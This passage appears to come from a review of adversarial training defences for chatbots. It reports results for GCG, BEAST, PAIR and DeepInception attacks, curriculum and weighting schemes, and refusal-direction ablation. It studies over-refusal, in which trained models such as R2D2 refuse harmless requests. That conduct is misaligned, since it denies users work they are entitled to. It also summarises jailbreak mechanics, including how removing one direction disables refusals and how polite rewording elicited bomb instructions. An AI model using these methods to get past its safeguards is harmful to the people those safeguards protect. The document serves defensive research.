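Fu and colleagues leave the constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ unspecified. The suffix lengths enter only through the ratio √M_test / M_train, so they conclude that training on suffixes of length Θ(√M) is enough to defend against suffixes of length Θ(M).

A quantity is Θ(√M) if, for large enough M, it stays between two fixed multiples of √M. The notation doesn't specify those multiples, so it doesn't imply that training on 10-token suffixes protects against 100-token suffixes. The training length needed could be 3 tokens or 300.

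For example, suppose a developer wants to hold √M_test / M_train at 0.5. An attack of 100 tokens then requires a training suffix of 20 tokens, because √100 / 20 = 0.5, and an attack of 400 tokens requires one of 40. Quadrupling the attack length therefore only doubles the required training length. This example illustrates the rate of growth but does not guarantee robustness in a real model, for which 0.5 may be far too high or needlessly low.

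The factor N² restricts the rule further. The theorem assumes that the suffix is at most a fixed multiple of the original prompt's length, so as suffixes get longer, prompts must eventually lengthen too, which increases N². If N grows in proportion to M_test, M_train must also grow in proportion to M_test to keep the last term constant, and the square-root rule no longer holds. The rule therefore applies only when prompt length is fixed, and the theorem's assumption then limits how long the suffix can be.

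The bound is also loose. In the full theorem, the part that doesn't depend on suffix length is already four times the error of a model that always outputs zero. So the theory gives a possible reason why short training suffixes might be enough, but relying on them requires experimental evidence.

### The same task with deeper transformers

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied the same regression task with larger models. They first proved that an attacker who can change an example without limit can force the one-layer linear model to give any answer by replacing a single example. Fu and colleagues introduced the limit ε partly in response to this result.

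Anwar and colleagues then trained eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers on prompts of 40 examples. Adversarial training against attacks on three examples made these models much more robust to attacks on seven, especially when the attacker changed the inputs rather than the answers. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' main claim, though the increase from three to seven is modest.

The deeper models seem to become robust differently from the linear model. Training against attacks on the inputs hardly reduced their accuracy on clean prompts, whereas the linear model becomes robust by shrinking every prediction, which makes it less accurate on clean prompts. Attacks that Anwar and colleagues derived for the linear model also failed to steer the GPT-2 models to a chosen answer, although they caused large errors. If an eight-layer transformer already solves this simple task differently, the formula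 for a one-layer model may not describe how a chatbot learns to ignore a suffix.

### Tests on chatbots

Fu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used LoRA to train six copies of each model, one for each suffix length (5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens). Each of the 125 updates used 8 attacked requests, paired with refusals, and 56 ordinary instructions. GCG ran for 150 iterations on each attacked request and tested 64 candidate suffixes per iteration.

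The trained models were tested on 100 harmful requests, using GCG suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens optimized for 500 iterations. The model answered each attacked request ten times, and the attack counted as successful if any answer was harmful. This strict standard makes the low success rates after training more impressive.

The clearest published figures come from an additional run on the larger Vicuna 13B. These are GCG's success rates:

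| Length of test suffix | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 30% | 11% |
| 40 | 96% | 53% | 6% |
| 80 | 96% | 67% | 6% |
| 120 | 98% | 68% | 7% |

Training on five-token suffixes protected the model well against suffixes of the same length but poorly against long ones. Training on 20-token suffixes worked about equally well at every length tested, including suffixes six times as long as any in training. With 20-token training and 100-token attacks, as in the worked example, attacks succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna 13B, 10% on Mistral and 3% on Llama 3. No test went beyond 120 tokens, so the example's 400-token case remains untested.

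Lengthening the training suffix from 20 to 30 tokens made less difference:

| Model and test attack | Trained on 20, tested on 5 | Trained on 20, tested on 120 | Trained on 30, tested on 5 | Trained on 30, tested on 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 8% | 11% | 11% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B, BEAST | 11% | 11% | 12% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 5% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, BEAST | 10% | 15% | 19% | 10% |

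Averaged over all eight test lengths, the extra ten tokens lowered GCG's success rate by about one percentage point on both models. Howe and colleagues also used BEAST, a gradient-free attack. Against it, the extra tokens helped slightly on Llama 3 but raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 18% on Mistral.

### The correlation with the predicted ratio

To test the theory, Fu and colleagues plotted attack success against √M_test / M_train for all 48 combinations of training and test length. Under GCG attacks, the correlation was above 0.7 on all five models and reached 0.87 on Qwen. When they trained Vicuna and Qwen with BEAST instead of GCG, the correlations under GCG attacks were 0.91 and 0.88.

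These correlations show that attacks succeed more often when test suffixes are long and training suffixes are short. They are weaker evidence for the square root itself, because other formulas that rise with one length and fall with the other would also correlate with attack success. For the 16 results on Vicuna 13B, the correlation is 0.97 with the predicted ratio and 0.90 with the plain ratio M_test / M_train. Replacing the square root with a logarithm also gives 0.97. The 48 points for each model come from only six training runs, so they are not independent, and the p-values that Fu and colleagues report are probably too small.

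The relationship was less consistent for attacks that the models had not met in training. Besides BEAST, Fu and colleagues tried three other suffix attacks:

- GCQ searches for a suffix by repeatedly querying the target. Its success had a correlation of about 0.7 with the ratio on Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen, but of zero on Llama 3.
- AmpleGCG uses a separate language model trained to write suffixes. The correlation was slightly negative on Llama 3 and Qwen.
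- A gradient-based attack by Zhu and colleagues, which shares the name AutoDAN with the genetic algorithm that Xhonneux and colleagues used, showed no significant correlation on Llama 2, Llama 3 or Qwen.

Training brought success rates for the last two attacks close to zero in most cases, leaving almost no variation for the ratio to predict, which can explain their results. A lack of variation doesn't account for the result for BEAST on Llama 3, where success rates ranged from 4% to 21% in the table's two training conditions and the correlation over all 48 points was only 0.26. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well and that developers may need several.

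Two further attacks, PAIR and DeepInception, don't use suffixes at all. DeepInception places the request in a fixed role-play prompt:

| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
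| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adversarial training reduced PAIR's success, but the length of the training suffix made no consistent difference. On Vicuna, longer training suffixes gave better protection against DeepInception, which is puzzling because its prompt has no suffix. Perhaps longer suffixes succeed more often during training and so push the model harder towards refusing, whatever form the attack takes. If so, part of the benefit of length against suffix attacks may come from a general increase in refusal rather than from practice on long suffixes.

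### Whether a longer suffix is a harder attack

Longer suffixes don't always make stronger attacks, because they are harder to optimise. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that, with a limited search budget, success on one model peaked at an intermediate length. With a good enough search, extra length would not weaken an attack, since the attacker could fill any unneeded positions with tokens that don't reduce its success.

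Fu and colleagues used the same number of GCG iterations at every length. Each iteration changes one token, so 500 iterations allow 100 changes per token in a 5-token suffix but only about 4 in a 120-token suffix. The longest test suffixes therefore gave the attacker the most freedom but were searched least thoroughly. An attacker who used more compute on a 120-token suffix might succeed more often than the 7% measured on Vicuna 13B. In training, the number of changes allowed per token likewise falls from 30 at length 5 to 3 at length 50.

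The difficulty of a given suffix length also depends on the model. Before adversarial training, GCG broke Vicuna 13B almost every time at any suffix length, so length was a poor measure of attack strength. Length mattered a great deal after training on 5-token suffixes but hardly at all after training on 20-token ones, when the shortest suffixes, if anything, worked best. In four of the five published GCG comparisons for models trained on 20 or 30 tokens, 5-token suffixes succeeded more often than 120-token ones. The differences were four to ten requests in 100, so some could be due to chance, but the ratio predicts that the longer suffixes would succeed more often. These models may have learned to recognise long runs of gibberish, which a 5-token suffix doesn't contain.

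The length of the rest of the prompt matters too. Anwar and colleagues found that longer prompts made their regression models more robust when the number of attacked examples was fixed, but that robustness was about the same at every prompt length when the proportion of attacked examples was fixed. If chatbots behave similarly, 20 adversarial tokens are a stronger attack after a one-sentence request than after a page of text, and suffix length alone would be an inaccurate measure of difficulty for a curriculum.

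### What a length curriculum could add

Fu and colleagues trained each model at a single suffix length, so their experiments test the choice of length but not a schedule that increases it. The theorem also assumes a constant length. In the regression model, all training runs that reach the minimum for the same final length produce the same predictions, whatever lengths they used earlier. A curriculum in that model could change how quickly training reaches the minimum, but not the result.

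Training chatbots on suffixes with a fixed length of 20 tokens already held GCG's success rate to 12% or less at all tested lengths on Vicuna 13B, Mistral and Llama 3, so a length curriculum could add little in these experiments. Gradual schedules helped image classifiers most when training on full-strength attacks prevented learning, and Fu and colleagues report no such failure even when training on 50-token suffixes.

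Gradually lengthening the suffixes might still save compute. Adversarial training of Vicuna 7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. Since training time rises almost linearly with suffix length, increasing the length steadily from 5 to 50 tokens would take about 15 hours. That is a quarter less than training on 50 tokens throughout, but more than training on 20 throughout, the faster alternative that the schedule would have to beat.

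Such a schedule would also end on long suffixes, and the models trained on longer suffixes were often weakest against short ones. Cai and colleagues' image classifiers similarly forgot weak attacks as training moved to stronger ones. A developer could guard against this by keeping some 5-token suffixes in every batch, but the mix of lengths might then provide the benefit even without increasing the length over time.

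## Ordering and weighting examples and training stages

A developer can change the attack by using more search steps, a larger radius or a longer suffix, or can keep the attack fixed and change the order of the training requests or how much each one counts towards the loss. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested an easy-to-hard order on three chatbots of eight or nine billion parameters. Their method, Staged-Competence, orders pairs of ready-made answers to harmful requests. It is not adversarial training, because none of the requests carries an optimised attack and GCG is used only in the tests.

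### Direct preference optimisation

Staged-Competence builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to teach a model to prefer one kind of answer to another. Each training example is a prompt x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

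Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model before training. h measures how far training has shifted the model towards the safe answer and away from the unsafe one. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and Kumar and colleagues set it to 0.1.

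A pair's influence on training is proportional to σ(−βh). This factor starts at 0.5, because h is zero while the model and the reference are identical, and falls to about 0.12 once h reaches 20. DPO therefore gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned, even without a curriculum.

### Scoring and sorting the pairs

To estimate how hard a pair is, Kumar and colleagues have the model answer the prompt before any training. A small sentence encoder, which converts a text into a list of numbers, then processes this reply ŷ and the two ready-made answers. The difficulty score, which they call the preference alignment margin, compares the three lists:

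$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the reply has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the unsafe one, m is 0.5 and the pair counts as easy. If the two values are swapped, m is −0.5 and the pair counts as hard.

The score takes little compute but is rough. It uses a single random reply, and the encoder processes only the first 256 tokens of each text. Kumar and colleagues also compute it only once, so it can't change as the model learns.

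Training then goes as follows:

1. Sort all the pairs from easy to hard, cut them into three equal buckets and start with the easiest bucket.
2. Train on the current bucket for five epochs, drawing each batch only from pairs whose position d in the bucket is at most c(t). The easiest pair has d = 0 and the hardest d = 1.
3. Make the trained model the new reference and move on to the next bucket.

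The limit c(t) comes from earlier work on machine translation:

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2},\qquad c_0=0.01$$

T is the number of training steps in the stage. A bucket holds about 2,460 pairs, so each stage begins with the 25 easiest. Half the bucket is available after a quarter of the steps, and all of it by the end.

This sampling changes how often the model trains on each pair, as well as when. A pair at position d becomes available at about t/T = d², and each available pair comes up more often while the pool is small. If the draws from the pool are uniform, the model uses the pair

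$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}}=2(1-d)$$

times as often as the average pair. The easiest pairs in each bucket therefore come up about twice as often as average, and the hardest hardly at all.

### Data, models and baselines

The two public preference datasets needed heavy cleaning. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two answers was safer. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had judged helpfulness. Kumar and colleagues kept a pair only if GPT-4o-mini judged the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. Of the 92,840 pairs, 10,931 remained, and about 7,400 of those went into training.

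Kumar and colleagues started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour. Before training, these models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark. They then trained the models with LoRA, using three random seeds for each method.

The comparisons include standard DPO in random order and three partial versions of the curriculum with the same total number of training steps. Sequential training uses a fixed easy-to-hard order, without stages or a growing pool. Sqrt-Competence applies the growing pool to the whole dataset at once. Curri-DPO has three stages, each with a new reference model, but uses random order within each stage.

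These are the rates of harmful answers. The columns for plain requests and prefilled answers average the three models, and the plain requests come from three benchmarks:

| Training | Plain requests | Prefilled answer | GCG, Llama 3 | GCG, Qwen3 | GCG, Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.6% | 31.6% | 16.4% |
| Sequential | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 9.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.3% | 21.7% | 7.7% |
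| Curri-DPO | 19.1% | 34.9% | 16.8% | 34.3% | 7.1% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% | 22.6% | 10.4% | 13.4% | 2.7% |

Staged-Competence did best in every column, but the size of its gain varied considerably between runs. On Qwen3, it lowered the rate on plain requests to 4.0% in a single run, but to an average of 13.3% over three seeds on a slightly different split of the data. The first version of the article reported average reductions of 16 points on plain requests and 20 points under attack, and the revised version reports 13.6 and 16.5.

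The models improved without refusing everything. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, they refused at most 1.6% of the time with either standard DPO or Staged-Competence. The original releases of the three models, which still had their safety training, had much less room to improve. Their largest improvement on any benchmark was from 6.7% to 3.8%, and Kumar and colleagues report no attack results for them.

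### Order, sampling and the moving reference

Sequential training differs from standard DPO only in training order, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of order. It lowered the rate of harmful answers to plain requests by about four points, less than a third of the full method's reduction. Against GCG, it helped on Llama 3 and Yi, but on Qwen3 the two-point difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. Kumar and colleagues did not test a hard-to-easy order, so it is unclear whether the direction matters or another fixed order would have worked as well.

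The growing pool, Sqrt-Competence, made a bigger difference, lowering the rate on plain requests by 9.7 points, but it also nearly removed the hardest pairs from training. The gain could come from introducing hard pairs gradually or from using fewer of them.

Making the trained model the new reference has its own effect, because it resets h to zero for every pair and so raises each pair's influence back to 0.5. Kumar and colleagues saw the model's preference for safe answers jump at each change of stage and end about 2.5 times as strong as with standard DPO. The new reference also differs from the original model, so the loss no longer ties the model to its starting point. Some of the advantage may therefore come simply from training that changes the model more, and a smaller β in standard DPO would also let h grow further. But Curri-DPO changes the reference in the same way and did little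 for Qwen3, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Transferred suffixes and attacks on the trained model

Kumar and colleagues optimised 20-token GCG suffixes for 398 requests, using 500 steps each. They ran this search against the original Llama, Qwen and Yi models and reused the suffixes on every model they had trained. An attacker with access to a trained model would instead search against that model.

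The transferred suffixes seem to have done little to elicit harmful answers. With standard DPO, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 23.6% of the time with the suffixes and 22.2% of the time on plain requests. On Qwen3 the rate was lower with the suffixes, at 31.6% against 38.1%. The comparison is loose because the suffixed and plain requests came from different benchmarks, but most of the apparent robustness to GCG could come from better refusal of plain requests.

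Three other attacks are more informative because Kumar and colleagues optimised them against each trained model, on 40 requests. These are BEAST, PAIR and an adaptive attack that finds a suffix by random search. The averages they publish for each model imply the following mean success rates for the three attacks:

| Model | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 25% |
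| Qwen3 8B | 49% | 40% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 34% | 9% |

On Llama 3 and Qwen3, the curriculum cut the success rate of the transferred GCG suffixes by more than half, but it cut the success rate of these stronger attacks by only a fifth to just over a quarter. For PAIR on Llama 3, the difference was within the variation between seeds. On Yi, by contrast, the success rate of random search fell from 38.3% to 5.8%.

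### From suffixes to reworded prompts

In *Adversarial Tuning*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2024) instead order a chatbot's training by type of attack, with token suffixes first and reworded requests second. To avoid running a full GCG search for every prompt, they group similar harmful requests and look for one suffix that works across each group. They accept new tokens only if a judge model finds that the suffix succeeds more often on other requests. They then start a short search on each request from the shared suffix. They fine-tune the chatbot with LoRA on the attacked requests, paired with safe answers written by GPT-4.

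To create the reworded prompts, one language model proposes a strategy, another writes a disguised version of the request, and a judge scores the target model's reply. If the attempt fails, the loop repeats with the earlier attempts as feedback. The target model has already been trained on suffixes, so this stage tests for remaining weaknesses.

This order probably doesn't run from easy to hard. R2D2 resisted GCG well but rewording attacks poorly, which suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses. *MixAT* trained on both kinds from the start and still reached strong results. Liu and colleagues report that their framework beat six other defences under five attacks, but this result doesn't show whether the improvement came from the order or from covering both kinds of attack.

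Reddy Shada's (2025) master's project at San José State University, *A Hierarchical Two-Stage Adversarial Training Framework for Defending LLMs Against Jailbreak Attacks*, adds a curriculum to a similar plan. It trains models first with a curriculum of gradient-based perturbations meant to protect against GCG, then on reworded prompts. The abstract reports lower attack success on every model and better results than three other defences (Self-Reminder, Unlearning and SmoothLLM), with LoRA changing 0.1% of the parameters. By its description, this project is the closest match to a curriculum against gradient-based token attacks on chatbots, but the abstract doesn't give the schedule, model names, success rates or a separate result for the curriculum.

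### Blocking one way of refusing after another

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) make training harder each round without using any attacked prompts. Their method relies on refusal directions, which are directions along which a chatbot's hidden-layer activations shift when it processes harmful requests, but mostly not when it processes harmless ones. Removing just one such direction makes many chatbots stop refusing. Coalson and Hong found that six different jailbreaks all weakened this direction, by up to 83%.

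Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the list of directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while every direction on the list is missing from its hidden layers. At the same time, keep its answers to 4,700 harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

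If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the whole list, the removal changes each hidden state h to

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Each round leaves the model with fewer ways to refuse, so difficulty rises as in a curriculum. But the model develops a new refusal direction only after training has blocked the old ones, so a developer couldn't freely reorder the rounds or begin with the last one.

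On Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% over the first seven rounds and then levelled off. More rounds also mean more training, so this drop alone is weak evidence that the growing list of removed directions helped. Coalson and Hong therefore tested a variant that removes only the newest direction in each round, and attacks succeeded about five times as often as they did against the full method. On Llama 3 8B, they then removed all ten learned directions at once from the finished model. The harmful answer rate was still only 1% with the full method, compared with 97% for the variant. A model trained with only the newest direction removed can keep relying on mechanisms from earlier rounds. Batch mixing addressed a similar problem in the step curriculum for images.

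Unlike Kumar and colleagues, Coalson and Hong optimised GCG directly against each finished model:

| Model | No added defence | Continuous adversarial training | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% | 19.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
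| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Latent adversarial training, which has no rounds of rising difficulty, did about as well against GCG as fail-closed alignment. Across all six attacks, the average success rate was 2.1% against latent adversarial training and 1.6% against fail-closed alignment, a difference just short of statistical significance. Fail-closed alignment had a clearer advantage on harmless prompts, where its models complied 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the latent ones. However, the fail-closed models' training data included 200 other prompts from XSTest, one of the two test sets. Even so, the fail-closed Llama 2 model's compliance on XSTest fell from 72% to 46%.

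### Giving the hardest examples more weight

WARDEN takes the opposite approach to an easy-first curriculum. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, designed it as an addition to continuous adversarial training. The attacks on the embeddings stay the same, but the examples with the highest loss count for more. The objective is

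$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\epsilon}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathcal{L}_\theta]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}$$

P gives every training example equal weight, and Q is any other way of distributing the weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q departs from equal weights. ε caps this departure, and κ adds a small penalty for it to keep the calculation stable. Training minimises the average loss under the least favourable weights that ε allows.

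The inner maximum looks expensive, but it reduces to a problem with a single unknown, λ:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\mathcal{L}_\theta/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}$$

In the gradient of this expression, example i has a weight proportional to exp(𝓛ᵢ/(λ + κ)). If two attacked requests have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 1.1 times the weight of the first when λ + κ is 20, 2.7 times when it is 2, and about 55 times when it is 0.5. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tried both learning λ along with the model's parameters and solving for the best λ at every training step.

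They applied both to the two versions of continuous adversarial training by Xhonneux and colleagues, one with ordinary conversations in the training data and one without. The table gives GCG's success rate, followed in brackets by the score on 40 simple harmless questions:

| Model and version | Equal weights | WARDEN, λ learned | WARDEN, λ solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, with conversations | 22.5% (90%) | 12.5% (100%) | 20% (97.5%) |
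| Zephyr 7B, without | 22.5% (97.5%) | 12.5% (55%) | 5% (47.5%) |
| Mistral 7B, with conversations | 32.5% (100%) | 17.5% (95%) | 17.5% (95%) |
| Mistral 7B, without | 55% (97.5%) | 52.5% (95%) | 27.5% (95%) |
| Llama 2 7B, with conversations | 32.5% (97.5%) | 22.5% (97.5%) | 20% (97.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B, with conversations | 22.5% (100%) | 0% (65%) | 17.5% (100%) |

WARDEN lowered GCG's success rate in every row. On Llama 3 it also improved MixAT, reducing GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 5%. However, some of the lowest rates came with heavy over-refusal. The Zephyr model with a 5% GCG success rate scored less than 50% on the simple harmless questions. The results on Mistral and Llama 2 are more convincing because performance on harmless questions hardly changed.

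The tests used only 40 attacked requests per model, so a drop from 22.5% to 12.5% means five successes instead of nine. Differences between training runs can be larger than that. GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time against a publicly released Llama 3 model trained by Xhonneux and colleagues' method, but 22.5% of the time against the copy that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained with equal weights.

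Too much emphasis on hard examples also weakened the defense. For Mistral trained without ordinary conversations, the average attack success rate across plain requests and three attacks was lowest, about 20.6%, when ε was near 0.1, and rose at larger ε. Fixing λ at 5 gave 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% from equal weights.

### Easy first or hard first

WARDEN gives more weight to the hardest examples in each batch from the start of training, when, according to the usual argument for a curriculum, they should disrupt learning. In the version that solves for λ, which was the most robust on Mistral, λ fell quickly, so the emphasis on hard examples became strong early. This version still did better than equal weights against GCG on all four models, which weakens the case for starting with easy examples.

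Staged-Competence, by contrast, beat standard DPO while using the hardest pairs in each bucket least. The two results concern different kinds of difficulty, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Kumar and colleagues score each pair once, by how closely the untrained model's reply resembles the unsafe answer. In WARDEN, hard examples are those on which the current model has a high loss under attack, so the set of hard examples changes as the model learns.

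WARDEN also places only limited emphasis on hard examples. In a batch of eight, an ε of 0.1 can raise a single example's weight from 12.5% to at most about 29%, so the easier examples still supply most of the training signal. This is much milder than training only on hard examples at the start, which made some image classifiers fail. A developer could turn WARDEN into a curriculum by raising ε from zero during training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues kept ε constant within each run, so their results don't show whether a gradual increase would work better.

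## Effects on general capability and refusal of harmless requests

A chatbot can withstand every attack by refusing every request, and some of the robust models described above, such as the most robust Zephyr model trained with WARDEN, have moved in that direction by refusing more harmless requests. Adversarial training can make a model less useful by taking up limited capacity, by shifting the model away from its original behaviour, or by teaching it to refuse anything worded like a harmful request.

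### Ordinary error and boundary error

The best-known formal account of the trade-off concerns classifiers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Hongyang Zhang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}=R_{\mathrm{nat}}+R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

The ordinary error, R_nat, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that it gets right until an allowed change pushes the input across a class boundary. If a classifier gets 13 of 100 images wrong and an attack can make it misclassify another 37, its error under attack is 50%.

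Reducing one part can increase the other. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has no boundary error but a very large ordinary error. The training method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed, TRADES, therefore has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

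The first term trains the classifier f to give the correct answer y on the clean input. In the second term, D measures how much an attack changes the output, whether or not that output was correct. A smaller λ puts more weight on stability under attack.

The split between ordinary and boundary error also works for a chatbot's replies to harmful requests, if a judge marks each reply as safe or unsafe. In *MixAT*'s tests, the original Zephyr 7B answered 85% of plain harmful requests, and at least one attack succeeded for every request. After continuous adversarial training, the model answered only 2.5% of the plain requests, but at least one attack still succeeded for 70% of them. Ordinary error almost disappeared, while boundary error rose from about 15% to at least 67.5%.

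This calculation leaves out harmless requests, where users would see most of the harm. An image classifier's clean accuracy and robustness are measured on the same images, so a loss of clean accuracy shows up as ordinary error. Chatbot developers test robustness on harmful requests and capability on other prompts. They could combine both in one sum by treating the chatbot as a classifier that should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. That sum would include needless refusals but not a decline in the quality of answers, because an answer has no single correct label. TRADES is therefore useful for describing a chatbot's refusals, but its theory doesn't predict how much general capability a chatbot must lose to become robust.

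### What the tests measure

Knowledge benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge consist of school science questions. These tests measure whether a model can pick the right option, which is different from giving a user a good answer.

A second language model judges the quality of open-ended replies. In MT-Bench, the judge scores each reply out of 10. AlpacaEval reports how often the judge prefers the tested model's reply to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, with a correction for reply length. A score of 50% means the judge rates the two models equally. Refusals lower both scores, but so do dull or confused answers.

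Over-refusal tests count how often a model answers harmless prompts. XSTest has 250 such prompts that look dangerous. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 more in the blunt style of the harmful training requests, including "Tell me how to kill a linux process". A model passes if it doesn't refuse, even if its answer is poor.

### How a model can keep its score and refuse ordinary requests

R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU in *MixAT*'s tests, almost the same as Zephyr's 56.2%. On XSTest it answered only 33.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with Zephyr's 98.8%.

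A model can refuse most requests in conversation and still do well on MMLU and ARC, partly because of the chat template, a set of markers that software puts around a user's message to indicate a conversation. Safety tests normally include the template, but Xhonneux and colleagues point out that the standard versions of MMLU and ARC leave it out. Refusals are even harder to detect with ARC because it is scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model never writes a reply.

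With the template added, R2D2's MMLU score fell to 47.8%, while Zephyr's fell only to 55.6%. In a separate test with the template, Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr refused none. Zephyr refused 217 after continuous adversarial training, so the problem was not unique to R2D2. R2D2 refused only about 5% of the questions, too few to account for all of its eight-point drop, although the two tests may not be directly comparable.

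The wording of a request also affects whether a model refuses it. The harmful requests used in training mostly begin with commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also explained how to build a bomb when they asked politely. R2D2 seems to have learned partly to refuse requests phrased as commands, which makes it both less helpful and less safe.

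The effect on safety looks smaller in a larger test. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded the harmful requests politely, R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of them, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr. Continuous adversarial training reduced Zephyr's rate to zero. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that the automatic judge missed several harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher.

### Results side by side

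*MixAT* provides the broadest comparison under common conditions. The table gives scores on the capability and over-refusal tests, with MT-Bench rescaled to 100, and GCG's success rate on 40 harmful requests:

| Base model and training | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench | XSTest answered | Blunt harmless requests answered | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, no defence | 56.2 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 98.8% | 100% | 85% |
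| R2D2 (from Mistral 7B) | 56.1 | 80.1 | 50.2 | 33.6% | 30% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B, continuous | 54.8 | 78.2 | 55.5 | 50.8% | 97.5% | 5% |
| Zephyr 7B, latent with penalty | 55.4 | 50.3 | 62.1 | 93.2% | 95% | 45% |
| Zephyr 7B, latent with harmless data | 22.9 | 31.7 | 54.4 | 38.4% | 45% | 20% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 55.8 | 81.4 | 54.3 | 74.0% | 97.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 60.8 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 98.0% | 100% | 47.5% |
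| Llama 3 8B, continuous | 58.0 | 79.7 | 65.7 | 48.4% | 65% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent with penalty | 58.3 | 73.1 | 67.3 | 63.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 59.1 | 80.4 | 55.6 | 40.0% | 85% | 22.5% |

One of the two Zephyr models trained with latent adversarial training protects general capability by penalizing departures from the original model, and the other does so by training on harmless conversations. *MixAT* trained both and found the method hard to tune, so these rows may understate what it can do. The Llama 3 model trained with this method is the version that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

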